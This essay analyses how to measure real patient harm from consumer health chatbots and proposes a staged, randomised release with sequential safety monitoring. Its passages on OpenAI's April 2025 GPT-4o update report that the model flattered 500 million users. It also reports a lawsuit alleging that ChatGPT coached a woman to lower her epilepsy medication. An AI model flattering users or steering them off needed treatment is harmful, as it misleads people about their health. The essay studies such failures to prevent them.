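Even a perfect monitor would find bad replies, not injured people, because the company rarely learns what users did next.

Two studies of an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya show that the number of harmful recommendations an AI makes can be a poor guide to how many patients are harmed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 clinics, in which the AI made actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those visits, the recommendation ended up in the patient's final notes. But a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the AI.

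The trial doesn't prove that the bad recommendations were harmless. Even if all 9,691 patients had been in the AI group, the rule of three would allow a rate of serious harm as high as one in 3,200. These patients also had clinicians, who could catch mistakes. But a company can't assume that a count of bad replies measures injuries, and the error could go in either direction. Bad replies might become less common without reducing injuries if the remaining mistakes were the ones people acted on.

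*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* makes a similar distinction for software that predicts patients' risks. Checking that a model is still accurate doesn't show whether patients are still doing well, and finding out whether the model affects how they do takes a comparison group. Very few people have done any of this with products in use. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after the development stage. They found 18 that met their criteria, and only some of those monitored a live product.

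Health systems are better placed to connect a chatbot's conversations to patient outcomes. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, explain that a hospital with a patient-facing chatbot can compare the transcript with records of whether the chatbot passed the case to a human, what the staff did next and how the patient fared. A company whose users are at home would have to piece together the same information from data that others hold.

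### Joining conversations to outcomes

The simplest way to find out about harms is to ask users. A week after someone describes chest pain, the assistant could ask whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. These follow-ups would cost the company almost nothing, and it could focus them on the few kinds of conversation where a mistake would be most dangerous.

The answers would be misleading if sick people were less likely to reply. Suppose 10,000 users with chest pain are told to stay at home and 100 of them have heart attacks. If 20% of the healthy users reply but only 5% of those who had heart attacks do, the company hears from 1,980 healthy people and five sick ones. The heart attack rate would appear to be about one in 400 instead of one in 100. Staff on the RotaTeq trial avoided this by phoning or visiting nearly every family, which a company could do for a few thousand users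 but not for millions.

A follow-up question can reveal a user's secret. A message asking how a pregnancy test turned out might appear on a phone that a partner or parent can see. The company would also have to keep a list of people with worrying symptoms so that it could contact them. It could reduce both risks by asking permission during the first conversation, showing the question only after the user logs in, and deleting the list after receiving the answers.

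With permission, the company could also check the medical records that people have already connected for an emergency visit or a new diagnosis in the 30 days after a conversation. This would include people who never answer questions, as long as their records keep updating. It would miss anyone who went to a hospital outside the connected system, and people who connect their records may differ from those who don't.

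The company would also need a fair comparison. Users the assistant sends to hospital will have more heart attacks than users it reassures, because it sends the sicker ones. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend random assignment where possible, and otherwise other designs, such as a comparison of places that got the software at different times. A company that first releases each new model to a random 10% of users could compare those users' hospital visits with everyone else's.

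People may object that they connected their records to get better answers, not to take part in research. Those records can include abortions, addictions and psychiatric diagnoses, and US health privacy law generally doesn't bind consumer apps the way it binds hospitals. Sentinel's design would help. The company could keep the conversations and the insurers could keep the claims, while an independent body matched people by scrambled identifiers and released only totals. This would still be riskier than what Sentinel does now, because it links two sets of data about the same person. The independent body would also have to suppress very small totals in case they identified someone.

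The third way is a public channel for reports about health assistants, open to users, families and doctors. Nearly half of FDA's drug reports come from people who aren't health professionals, so the public would use such a channel. Each report could include the product's name, the version and the date. With enough reports, analysts could use the same two-by-two table to compare one assistant with all the others, and language models could do much of the coding of reports, as Li and colleagues found. The reports would still lack a denominator unless companies had to publish how many people used each version. They would also surge after well-publicised lawsuits.

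A report is much more useful with the conversation attached, but a transcript may contain a person's whole medical history, and often somebody else's, since many people ask about a child or a parent. FDA has the same problem with drug reports. It publishes the coded fields but not the written accounts, so outside researchers may have to file a freedom of information request to read what happened, as Cutroneo and colleagues point out. A reporting system for chatbots could let people choose which messages to attach, give the full text only to investigators, and publish the chatbot's version, the type of mistake and the outcome.

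## How a chatbot differs from a drug

Patients usually can't get an unapproved drug outside a trial, but people waiting for a new health feature can still ask the ordinary chatbot. This difference weakens the case for phased release, though some other differences strengthen it.

### What a limited release limits

When OpenAI gave a small group access to ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said ChatGPT would suggest the feature to anyone who started a health conversation elsewhere. The suggestion doesn't seem to have worked very well. In July, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside the feature, and this finding led to that month's redesign.

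Even people who had ChatGPT Health used it for fewer than three in ten of their health conversations, and the hundreds of millions without it kept asking ordinary ChatGPT. If OpenAI had set strict criteria for letting more people into the feature, those criteria would have applied to only a tiny share of the health advice it was giving.

The 70% is a share of conversations, though, and some conversations matter much more than others. One of OpenAI's examples is a person looking for recipes who wants ChatGPT to remember a food allergy. People with worrying symptoms may have used the feature more often than average, or they may have used it less because they were too frightened to think about which part of the app they were in. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown.

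A limited release controls who can connect their medical records, although people can also upload them by hand. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 41% of people who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. In an April survey of people who use ChatGPT for health, 17% had uploaded bloodwork and 11% had uploaded prescriptions, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

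Connecting a whole medical record creates risks that uploading one blood test does not. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on a user's list after they stop taking it, so ChatGPT could base advice on a drug the person no longer takes. Testing with a small cohort of users who have connected their records is a good way to look for that mistake.

The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that access to records may also make people trust the answers more. The product name "Health" might have a similar effect. A company could test this by showing people the same answers with and without the health branding and asking what they would do.

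Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms, so the FDA should act against it as an unregulated device. OpenAI said in January that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Even if Martin is right, action against ChatGPT Health alone would not affect most health conversations, which take place outside it.

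The access problem therefore weakens the case for phases that apply only to a feature, but not the case for introducing each new model in phases. This is because the company still decides who gets a new model first, and that model answers health questions everywhere in the chatbot.

A randomised waitlist has less statistical power when people with access to a feature hold many of their conversations outside it. Suppose 30% of their conversations take place inside the feature, and it affects how often people put off care only through those conversations. The difference between people with access and people still waiting would then be about 30% of what it would be if they used the feature every time. The number of people a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of that difference, so this trial would need about 11 times as many (1 ÷ 0.3²).

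### Who joins first

People who sign up early for a health feature probably differ from those who get it later. The best evidence is indirect, because it covers everyone who uses chatbots for health, not just early users. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% used chatbots for health, though the share varied a lot between groups.

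| | Group with higher use | Group with lower use |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 29: 44% | 65 and over: 17% |
| Education | College degree: 44% | High school or less: 23% |
| Family income | Upper: 48% | Lower: 28% |
| Feelings about the spread of AI | More excited: 60% | More concerned: 21% |

Surveys disagree about whether AI use varies with income and education. HIT Consultant (2026) reported that the venture fund Rock Health found no meaningful differences by either. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*, a survey covering several countries, found that previous training in AI had the strongest association with using chatbots for health, though the association was weak.

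It is harder to say whether early users are sicker. Rock Health found that AI users get more health care than non-users. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports that, among Americans aged 12 to 21, those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice as those who had not. These users may have more health problems, but they also have a doctor who might catch a chatbot's mistake.

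Other users have no such backup. KFF found that 18% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, it was 38%. These people presumably have fewer medical records to connect, and so less reason to join a waitlist for a product that reads records. If so, the first cohort would leave out many of the people a mistake would hurt most. Liu, a biomedical informatics researcher at Vanderbilt, also warns that poor health literacy may increase the risks of these products.

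None of this describes the people who got ChatGPT Health first. OpenAI quotes one of them in its launch announcement, a technical program manager with several overlapping health problems, but one testimonial is not evidence about the rest. Hutnyan (2026) says in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that researchers still know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI on their own.

People who sign up early for a chatbot can differ from those who use it later. Drug trials have this problem too, since volunteers are often healthier than the patients who later take the drug. Admitting people from a waitlist in random order makes those admitted first similar to those still waiting, but it doesn't solve the problem, because everyone on the list wanted the product early.

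Choosing each cohort deliberately would help correct for self-selection among early users. A company can set quotas for age, internet skills and access to a doctor, and invite people who would never have joined a waitlist. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice to one in 500 users over 65. In a cohort of 3,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 26% if only 5% of users are that old, but 70% if 20% are. Early self-selection is therefore a reason to distrust good results from enthusiasts and to make each cohort different from the last as well as larger.

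### No fixed dose

A drug trial tests a known dose for a known illness. Generative AI devices may accept open-ended questions, do many different tasks and give varying answers to similar questions (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). One person in a cohort might ask a health assistant about a rash once, while another describes panic attacks to it every night for a month, yet each counts as one user. A company should therefore report how many conversations there were on each kind of problem as well as the size of its cohort, because even a large cohort could have asked for thousands of recipes and brought up hardly any emergencies.

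A health assistant also has no obvious low starting dose. The closest equivalent would be to start with easy tasks, such as explaining lab results, and add advice about symptoms later. This is only partly sensible, because someone who asks about a cholesterol test may mention chest pain in the next message. Even an assistant that only explains lab results must recognise the danger and tell them to call an ambulance, so the company can't leave the most dangerous task until the last phase.

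Advice also differs from a drug because it can't hurt anyone until someone acts on it. A user who doubts a chatbot can ignore it, while a pill works the same way whether or not the patient trusts it. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a late-2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, and 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe.

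In a Gallup survey, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health said it had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that a quarter of Americans have ever used AI for health, since 14% of a quarter of American adults would be about nine million. Both numbers are large, but neither is a count of injuries, because some of the skipped visits would have been unnecessary.

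Users can prevent harm by not acting on a dangerous reply, but some are more likely to do this than others. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous and early users act on a tenth of those replies, one reply in 10,000 leads to a dangerous decision. If later users are more trusting and act on half of them, the rate rises to one in 2,000, even though the model hasn't changed. This is a reason to test the chatbot with people as well as on written cases, and to keep measuring what people do as it reaches new groups.

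### One mistake for everyone

Doctors make different mistakes from one another. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1% chance of not knowing that a particular symptom is dangerous. About ten of them won't know, and a patient who sees one of the ten can get a second opinion. If a single model replaces all the doctors and has the same 1% chance of being wrong about the symptom, there is a 99% chance that no patient gets bad advice about it and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but the worst case is much worse, and a patient who asks the same chatbot again may get the same bad advice.

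Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, but a new drug reaches patients one prescription at a time, over months or years. OpenAI started rolling out its flattering GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all.

Health advice from chatbots is also concentrated in a few products. EMARKETER's January 2026 survey found that 84% of consumers who use AI for health information use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini. Free and paid ChatGPT accounts can have different models, but a fault in the free model alone could still reach a huge number of people. If other companies build health products on that model, the fault may appear in those too, and a phased release of one product would not contain it.

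This is probably the difference that best supports using phases. A fault that everyone shares will show up in a small group if it is common enough, and the small group limits how many people it can hurt. If OpenAI had kept the GPT-4o update at 1% of its users until the complaints came in, about five million people would have received it instead of 500 million.

But OpenAI's update had already passed an A/B test on a small group, because the company wasn't measuring flattery. A small first stage catches a shared fault only if the testers measure for it.

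### Taking a model back

According to OpenAI, it watched the new model for two days after the rollout and by Sunday knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, whereas RotaShield was on sale for about 14 months.

Fast withdrawal limits the harm from faults that people notice quickly, but most of the harm from other faults happens before anyone notices them. Suppose a fault injures 100 people a day and takes 90 days to notice. If withdrawal takes another 30 days, as it might with a physical product, 12,000 people are injured. If withdrawal takes one day, the total is 9,100. The faster withdrawal prevents only about a quarter of the injuries, while noticing the fault after nine days instead of 90 would prevent most of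 them.

Some advice also can't be undone. A family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who, they say, stopped taking her epilepsy medication after ChatGPT coached her to (Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). The court has not yet decided whether ChatGPT was responsible. If the family is right, replacing the model the next day would not have helped her unless someone had also told her to start taking her medication again.

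Old advice may also persist in other ways after the model that gave it is replaced. ChatGPT can form memories from health conversations and use them to personalise later ones, so a mistaken conclusion might carry over to a new model. When someone disconnects their records, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in their conversations stays until they delete them. A plan for withdrawing a health assistant should therefore cover finding bad advice, correcting memories based on it and warning the people who received it, as well as restoring the previous model.

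A chatbot's release is easy to reverse, which weakens the case for long trials to detect harms that are obvious, quick and minor. But reversing it does little for someone who has already had a seizure, or against harm that builds up slowly.

### What people would otherwise do

In a drug trial, researchers choose what the control group gets, but a health assistant's users would otherwise have done many different things. In KFF's poll, 41% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford one. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of adults in households earning under $24,000 a year had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

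OpenAI says that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). A clinic that opens 40 hours a week is closed for 76% of the week, so people asking at random times would produce about the same figure. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because they can't reach a doctor. Users still can't see their usual doctor outside those hours, but many of their questions could presumably wait until morning.

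Whether an assistant looks helpful or harmful can depend on the comparator. Suppose that of 1,000 people who need care today, 700 would get it if left to themselves, 900 if a health assistant urged them to, and 970 if they called a nurse.

| What they would have done without the assistant | Change in the number who get care |
|---|---|
| All would have decided alone | 200 more |
| 80% alone, 20% would have called a nurse | 146 more |
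| 20% alone, 80% would have called a nurse | 16 fewer |
| All would have called a nurse | 70 fewer |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same product could help in one town and do harm in another. They also show why comparing a chatbot with doctors isn't enough for a company to tell whether it will help or harm. That comparison is right for people who would otherwise have seen a doctor, but it sets far too high a standard for people who would otherwise have waited.

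Search engines no longer work well as an AI-free comparison for a chatbot, because many now put AI-generated summaries above the results, according to KFF. Almost nobody in a control group would go without AI, so a trial would mostly compare one kind of AI advice with another. The difference between the groups' results would probably be smaller than between a drug and a placebo, so the trial would need more participants.

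A company could ask some users, before the assistant answers, what they would do if they couldn't use it. The company would have to skip the question when someone might be having an emergency. People don't always do what they expect to do, but their answers would be better than those they would give weeks later if asked whether a chatbot had changed their minds. The company could then report results separately for people who had planned to see a doctor and people who had planned to wait.

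Because the comparator is mixed, there is less reason to delay a health assistant's release until it matches a doctor. However, a control group becomes more important in the early phases, because without one nobody can tell which row of the table applies.

### Whether early users are research subjects

Before people take an experimental drug in a trial, an ethics board reviews the study and they sign a consent form. People who join a waitlist for a chatbot usually just accept the terms of service. Whether accepting the terms is enough depends partly on whether the release counts as research.

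The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research ethics, defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* cites this definition to explain why a test that used only published questions needed no review. If a company gave some users a new health assistant and then tracked their hospital visits, those users would seem to be human subjects. But the Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it usually doesn't bind a company testing its own product with its own money. If the FDA treated the assistant as an unapproved device, the agency's rules for clinical studies would generally require consent and ethical review.

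Two chatbots may feel much the same to patients even when only one is studied under rules that require their consent. In January 2024, clinics run by the AIDS Healthcare Foundation began using a conversational AI to answer patients' questions, including about HIV prevention. The clinics told patients that AI had written the replies. *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* later analysed whether the AI had helped people start and keep taking preventive medication. An ethics board decided that this study was not human subjects research because it used existing data without names, so the researchers didn't need consent. By contrast, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports a trial in China that had ethical approval and participants' informed consent. The researchers told participants not to manage a disease on the chatbot's advice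 without a clinician.

Companies have sometimes treated terms of service as consent. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell published an experiment in which they had changed the emotional content of users' news feeds. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recounts their argument that users had consented by accepting a data policy that mentioned research. Critics replied that academic ethics requires clear communication with participants. Danah Boyd, a former board chair of the Crisis Text Line, which offers counselling by text message, knew that "no one would read" the service's terms, according to *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*.

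There is a reasonable argument for not asking users for consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment on fighting abuse in a social network, in which the company's reviewers accepted the terms of service as sufficient consent. A consent form might have changed how people behaved, and those who agreed might have differed from other users. Both concerns apply to a health assistant, whose early users are already unusual.

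*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) explains that the Common Rule allows research without consent when the risk is extremely low and consent is hard to get. A comparison of two button colours would qualify. A trial of advice about chest pain is too risky to meet the first condition. If it recruits from a waitlist, it also fails the second, because everyone on the list has to sign up and can be asked for consent then.

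OpenAI has already run a chatbot trial with MIT, a study of loneliness and emotional dependence reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). An ethics board approved the trial, participants explicitly consented to the use of their conversations, and each person who finished received $100. In its January announcement of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI said early access would help it learn and refine the product, but it did not mention an ethics board.

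The law professor Glenn Cohen told Harvard Law Today that chatbot companies keep private control of the data and the benefits, while All of Us, a government programme that collects Americans' health data for research, has transparent terms and is accountable to the public. A company that asked early users to accept some risk could share some of the benefit by publishing its findings, including failures.

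A company can monitor a chatbot for crashes without a consent form, but it needs one to randomly assign people different health advice and track what happens to them, whatever it calls the exercise. This strengthens the case for phases, because a company can explain an experiment to 3,000 people and answer their questions, but it can't do that for 300 million. Users who declined would also give up less than many patients who decline a drug trial, since they could still use the ordinary chatbot. To check whether asking for consent had skewed the sample, the company could record how many people declined and compare their ages with those of the people who agreed.

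## A staged release worked through with numbers

Suppose a company wants to release a health assistant that can read users' medical records, and eventually expects ten million users. Each user has one health conversation a week, and a physician needs ten minutes to read each conversation. The rates and pass marks in this example are assumptions, except those taken from named studies.

The company first has to decide what counts as harm. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI judge rate 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The judge rated about one in five high-risk. By that definition, 1,000 users would have about 800 high-risk conversations in four weeks, and no assistant would be released beyond a small cohort. In this example, a reply therefore counts as dangerous only if two physicians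 agree that following it could cause death, a hospital stay or lasting injury. The physicians need to see the user's history, because about one in four of the conversations that the AI judge had rated safe looked unsafe to it when it was given more information about the person asking.

The company also counts late arrivals, meaning people who reach hospital dangerously late. Without the assistant, one person in 1,500 does so in any eight-week period.

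### The five stages

| Stage | Question | Harm counted | What physicians read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated emergencies | Does the assistant recognise an emergency? | Advice to wait when the patient needs emergency care | 600 of 3,000 conversations |
| Shadow deployment | Does it understand real messages and records? | Dangerous drafts, which no patient sees | 1,000 of 5,000 drafts |
| 1,000 supervised users | Is it safe in whole conversations with real people? | Dangerous replies and injuries | All 4,000 conversations |
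| 30,000 users, 30,000 waiting | Does access change whether people get care in time? | Late arrivals, postponed care and dangerous replies | 3,000 of 240,000 conversations, and records of possible late arrivals |
| General release | Do rarer harms appear? | The same | 1,000 conversations a week |

If a result falls between the two marks, the company fixes the fault and repeats the stage with new cases or users.

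| Stage | Move on if | Stop if | Smallest harm likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated emergencies | At most 30 misses, and at most 5 in 100 for any one illness | More than 90 misses, or 20 in 100 for any one illness | 1 miss in 333 emergencies, or 1 in 11 for one illness |
| Shadow deployment | At most 2 dangerous drafts | 5 dangerous drafts, or the same error twice | 1 draft in 250, or 1 in 1,667 for under-triage |
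| 1,000 supervised users | At most 1 dangerous reply | 3 dangerous replies, or a serious injury the advice may have caused | 1 user in 333 |
| 30,000 users, 30,000 waiting | No weekly alarm, and no significant excess of harm at the end | An alarm that physicians confirm, or a significant excess | Late arrivals rising from 20 to 42, or postponed care from 5% to 5.5% of users |
| General release | No excess among the first million users after eight weeks | A confirmed excess, or a dangerous reply that recurs after a fix | 1 extra late arrival per 9,400 users |

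For the three smaller stages, "likely to show" means a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, calculated with the rule of three. For the other two, it means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between groups.

**Simulated emergencies.** Physicians invent 600 patients, 20 for each of 30 illnesses, with medical records that include typical mistakes such as an outdated drug list. A program plays each patient five times, with different wording each time. Each patient is paired with another who has similar symptoms but a mild cause, such as chest pain from lifting boxes. The assistant may send at most 10% of these mild cases to hospital, so that it can't pass the test by sending everyone.

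The company learns less from five wordings of one case than from five different cases. If the results for different wordings of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 conversations give as much information as 3,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1,000, independent ones. With 60 patients in 50 wordings each, they would give only as much as 118. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a reading test with several questions on each passage, where accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error.

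**Shadow deployment.** Patients write to a clinic and its staff reply as usual, while the assistant drafts replies that nobody uses. A program picks out every draft that recommends less urgent care than the clinician did, perhaps 250 of the 5,000. Physicians read those and a random 750 of the rest. The company has to set its own pass marks because, as El Arab and colleagues point out, no formal guidance exists for such trials in healthcare.

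**1,000 supervised users.** Google and a Boston hospital have run a smaller version of this stage. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 patients typed their symptoms to Google's chatbot AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat over a video link and could interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, the chat caused serious distress, clinical harm was possible, or the patient asked to stop. After ten patients, the team paused to check that the supervision worked.

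No physician stopped a chat, though three made remarks to the patient. One ruled out a possible emergency, and another explained when to seek emergency care. The result is encouraging, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. A public assistant would have to handle all of these.

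The company can't arrange a video call with every user who has a question at 3 a.m., but it could have physicians review replies, as Alan Health does for its chatbot Mo. Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Over four weeks, 1,000 users would start about six conversations an hour. Reviewing them would take all of one physician's time, so the company would need two on duty day and night.

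A version that gives one dangerous reply in 10,000 conversations would pass this stage 94% of the time, while a version that gives one in 1,000 would pass 9% of the time. These odds can't be calculated for Utah's physician review thresholds, because they have no pass mark.

### Delayed access by random assignment

The company now has to find out whether people with the assistant fare better or worse than they otherwise would. It can get a fair comparison from the waitlist:

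1. It asks people on the list to join a study, and 60,000 agree. All of them connect their medical records and answer the same questions about their health.
2. A computer picks 30,000 at random to get access now. The others wait eight weeks.
3. The company follows both groups in the same way, by checking their records for hospital visits and asking whether they put off care.
4. It compares everyone offered access with everyone told to wait, including people who never opened the assistant. Comparing only active users would be misleading, because sicker people probably use it more.
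5. The people who waited get access.

Researchers use this design when they don't want to deny anyone the treatment. *Brothers Building Brothers by Breaking Barriers*, the protocol for a trial of an online programme for 60 young men with HIV, gives that reason for choosing it. Getting consent inside an app is also practical. In the Google Health trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, everyone consented electronically, and an ethics board approved the study.

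About 20 people in the waiting group will arrive late at hospital. If the assistant raises that number to 42 among users, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. It can detect much smaller proportional increases in common harms. If 1,500 people in the waiting group put off care they needed, it could detect a rise to about 1,650 among users.

Waiting can change what people do. *Exploratory mixed methods analysis of self-authored content from participants*, from a trial of an online alcohol programme, cites a suggestion that being made to wait may be worst for people most ready to change. Someone promised a health assistant next month might hold back a question they would otherwise have taken to a doctor. That would make the waiting group look worse and the assistant look better than it is. The company should tell people to seek care as usual, though some will probably wait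 anyway.

The same method works during general release. In *Web-Based Mindfulness Intervention for Reducing Perceived Stress in Health Care Professionals*, researchers randomly assigned six groups of health workers to three start dates two months apart. The company could similarly admit the first million people in random order while another million wait.

### Checking the results every week

Eight weeks is too long to wait to learn that an assistant is hurting people, but running an ordinary significance test on the data every week would produce too many false alarms. Vaccine researchers solved this problem with the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT).

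They developed it for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, through which the CDC gets weekly counts of illnesses after vaccination from large health plans. The original method required them to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to test for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that this method led to opposite conclusions about one new vaccine, depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. Martin Kulldorff, one of the statisticians, then devised a version that estimates the increase from the data.

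The test compares the number of cases so far, *c*, with the number expected if the product is harmless, *μ*. When *c* is larger than *μ*, the test statistic is

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the data fit the increased risk estimated from them, c ÷ μ, than no increase.

Before the stage begins, the company decides to stop monitoring once the expected number of late arrivals reaches 20, accept a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, and never raise an alarm on fewer than three late arrivals. For those choices, a table in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives a critical value of 3.29. The company expects 2.5 late arrivals a week among its 30,000 users, but suppose about twice as many occur.

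| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | LLR | Alarm at 3.29? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.38 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.29 | No |
| 3 | 7.5 | 14 | 2.24 | No |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 3.86 | Yes |

In week 4, the calculation is (10 − 20) + 20 × ln 2, or 3.86. With 19 cases, the result would have been 3.20, just below the threshold. An ordinary test would have raised the alarm in week 3, since a harmless product would produce 14 or more cases by then only about 2% of the time. The threshold here is higher because the data are checked every week.

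Kulldorff and Silva calculate that this test has a 94% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk, on average between the second and third weeks. It would almost certainly detect a tripling, typically after about a week, but it has only a 49% chance of detecting a 50% increase. These figures assume continuous monitoring, and the company would also have to wait for the hospital records to arrive.

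The test can mislead if the expected number is wrong. When the vaccine researchers tried their system on old data, better record-keeping had made seizures appear more common over time. As a result, Davis writes, a newer and safer whooping cough vaccine looked worse than the one it replaced. A flu outbreak could similarly make a harmless assistant look dangerous.

The waiting group solves that problem because it goes through the same outbreak. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes a version of MaxSPRT for comparing two groups. If the groups are the same size and the assistant is harmless, each new late arrival is equally likely to come from either group. But this version is slower, because chance affects both counts. With 20 late arrivals among users and ten among people waiting, the LLR would be 1.70 instead of 3.86, too low to raise an alarm. The company should run both tests,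 pausing access when the faster one raises an alarm and using the comparison group to help decide whether the assistant caused the extra late arrivals. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a similar pairing for a vaccine against the respiratory virus RSV, with rapid weekly tests followed by a larger study.

Software companies already have most of the tools for this. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix continuously monitors small releases and stops faulty ones automatically. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), Zhao, Liu and Deb of Uber proposed comparing randomly chosen groups as a feature spreads, using measures such as logins, orders and crashes. In their example, a feature goes from 1% of users to everyone in five days. They also found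 that treating one person's repeated visits as independent raised too many false alarms, so the health company should count people who arrive late rather than their visits.

### Choosing which conversations to read

The 30,000 users have 240,000 conversations in eight weeks, and the physicians have time to review 3,000. Suppose 60 of the 240,000 contain a dangerous reply. A random sample of 3,000 would include fewer than one of them on average and would have a 47% chance of including none.

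A program can first sort the conversations by risk. Sorting by topic alone would help, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found high-risk replies in 33–48% of conversations about symptoms and existing conditions, but in only 8–12% of those about general health information. The program should also use the medical records, because fitness advice looked safe in their study until the AI judge had information about the user's illnesses.

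Suppose the program labels 12,000 conversations as high-risk and catches 48 of the 60 dangerous replies.

| | High-risk | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Dangerous replies among them | 48 | 12 |
| Conversations physicians read | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous replies they can expect to find | 8 | 0.05 |
| Conversations each one read stands for | 6 | 228 |

The physicians would find about eight dangerous replies, nearly 11 times as many as in a random sample of the same size. This gain is realistic, judging by Pinterest's use of the same approach to measure how often people see banned content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approach found 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample.

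The raw result, eight in 3,000, would make dangerous replies look more than ten times as common as they are. To estimate the true rate, the company divides each finding by the chance that its conversation was picked. Physicians read one in six high-risk conversations, so each dangerous reply found there counts as six, and the eight they found count as 48, or one in 5,000 conversations. The true rate is one in 4,000. The estimate is too low because the physicians found none of the 12 dangerous replies in the other group.

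If they had found one of those 12, it would have counted as 228 and raised the estimate to one in 870. A mistaken finding would raise it just as much, which is another reason to have a second physician confirm each finding.

Risk-based sampling is also worse at showing that an assistant is safe. If physicians find no dangerous replies in 1,000 of the other conversations, that group could still contain up to 684. If they found none in 3,000 conversations chosen at random, there could be at most 240 among all 240,000. The company should therefore use the risk-based sample mainly to find faults it can fix, and keep reading a fair number of conversations that look harmless. Weighting a sample too heavily towards risk can also make an estimated rate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate weighting made the estimate more precise, but very strong weighting gave a margin of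 error almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did.

### A new model halfway through

Four weeks into the randomised stage, the company learns that its supplier is about to retire the underlying model. It can't assume the replacement is safer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. That is a good reason to test again, although nobody had assigned the models at random, so people may have asked the newer ones harder questions.

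The company should run the simulated emergencies first, because they can be done overnight. It should give both models the same cases and compare the answers one by one, as Miller recommends. Suppose the old model missed ten of the 3,000 emergencies and the new one misses 28, both within the limit of 30. Both models missed the same eight cases, so those cases don't help show which is better. The new model fixed two of the old one's mistakes and made 20 new ones. That difference is 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant, so the new model is probably worse even though it passed. If the company had treated the results as two separate tests, the difference would have been 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance.

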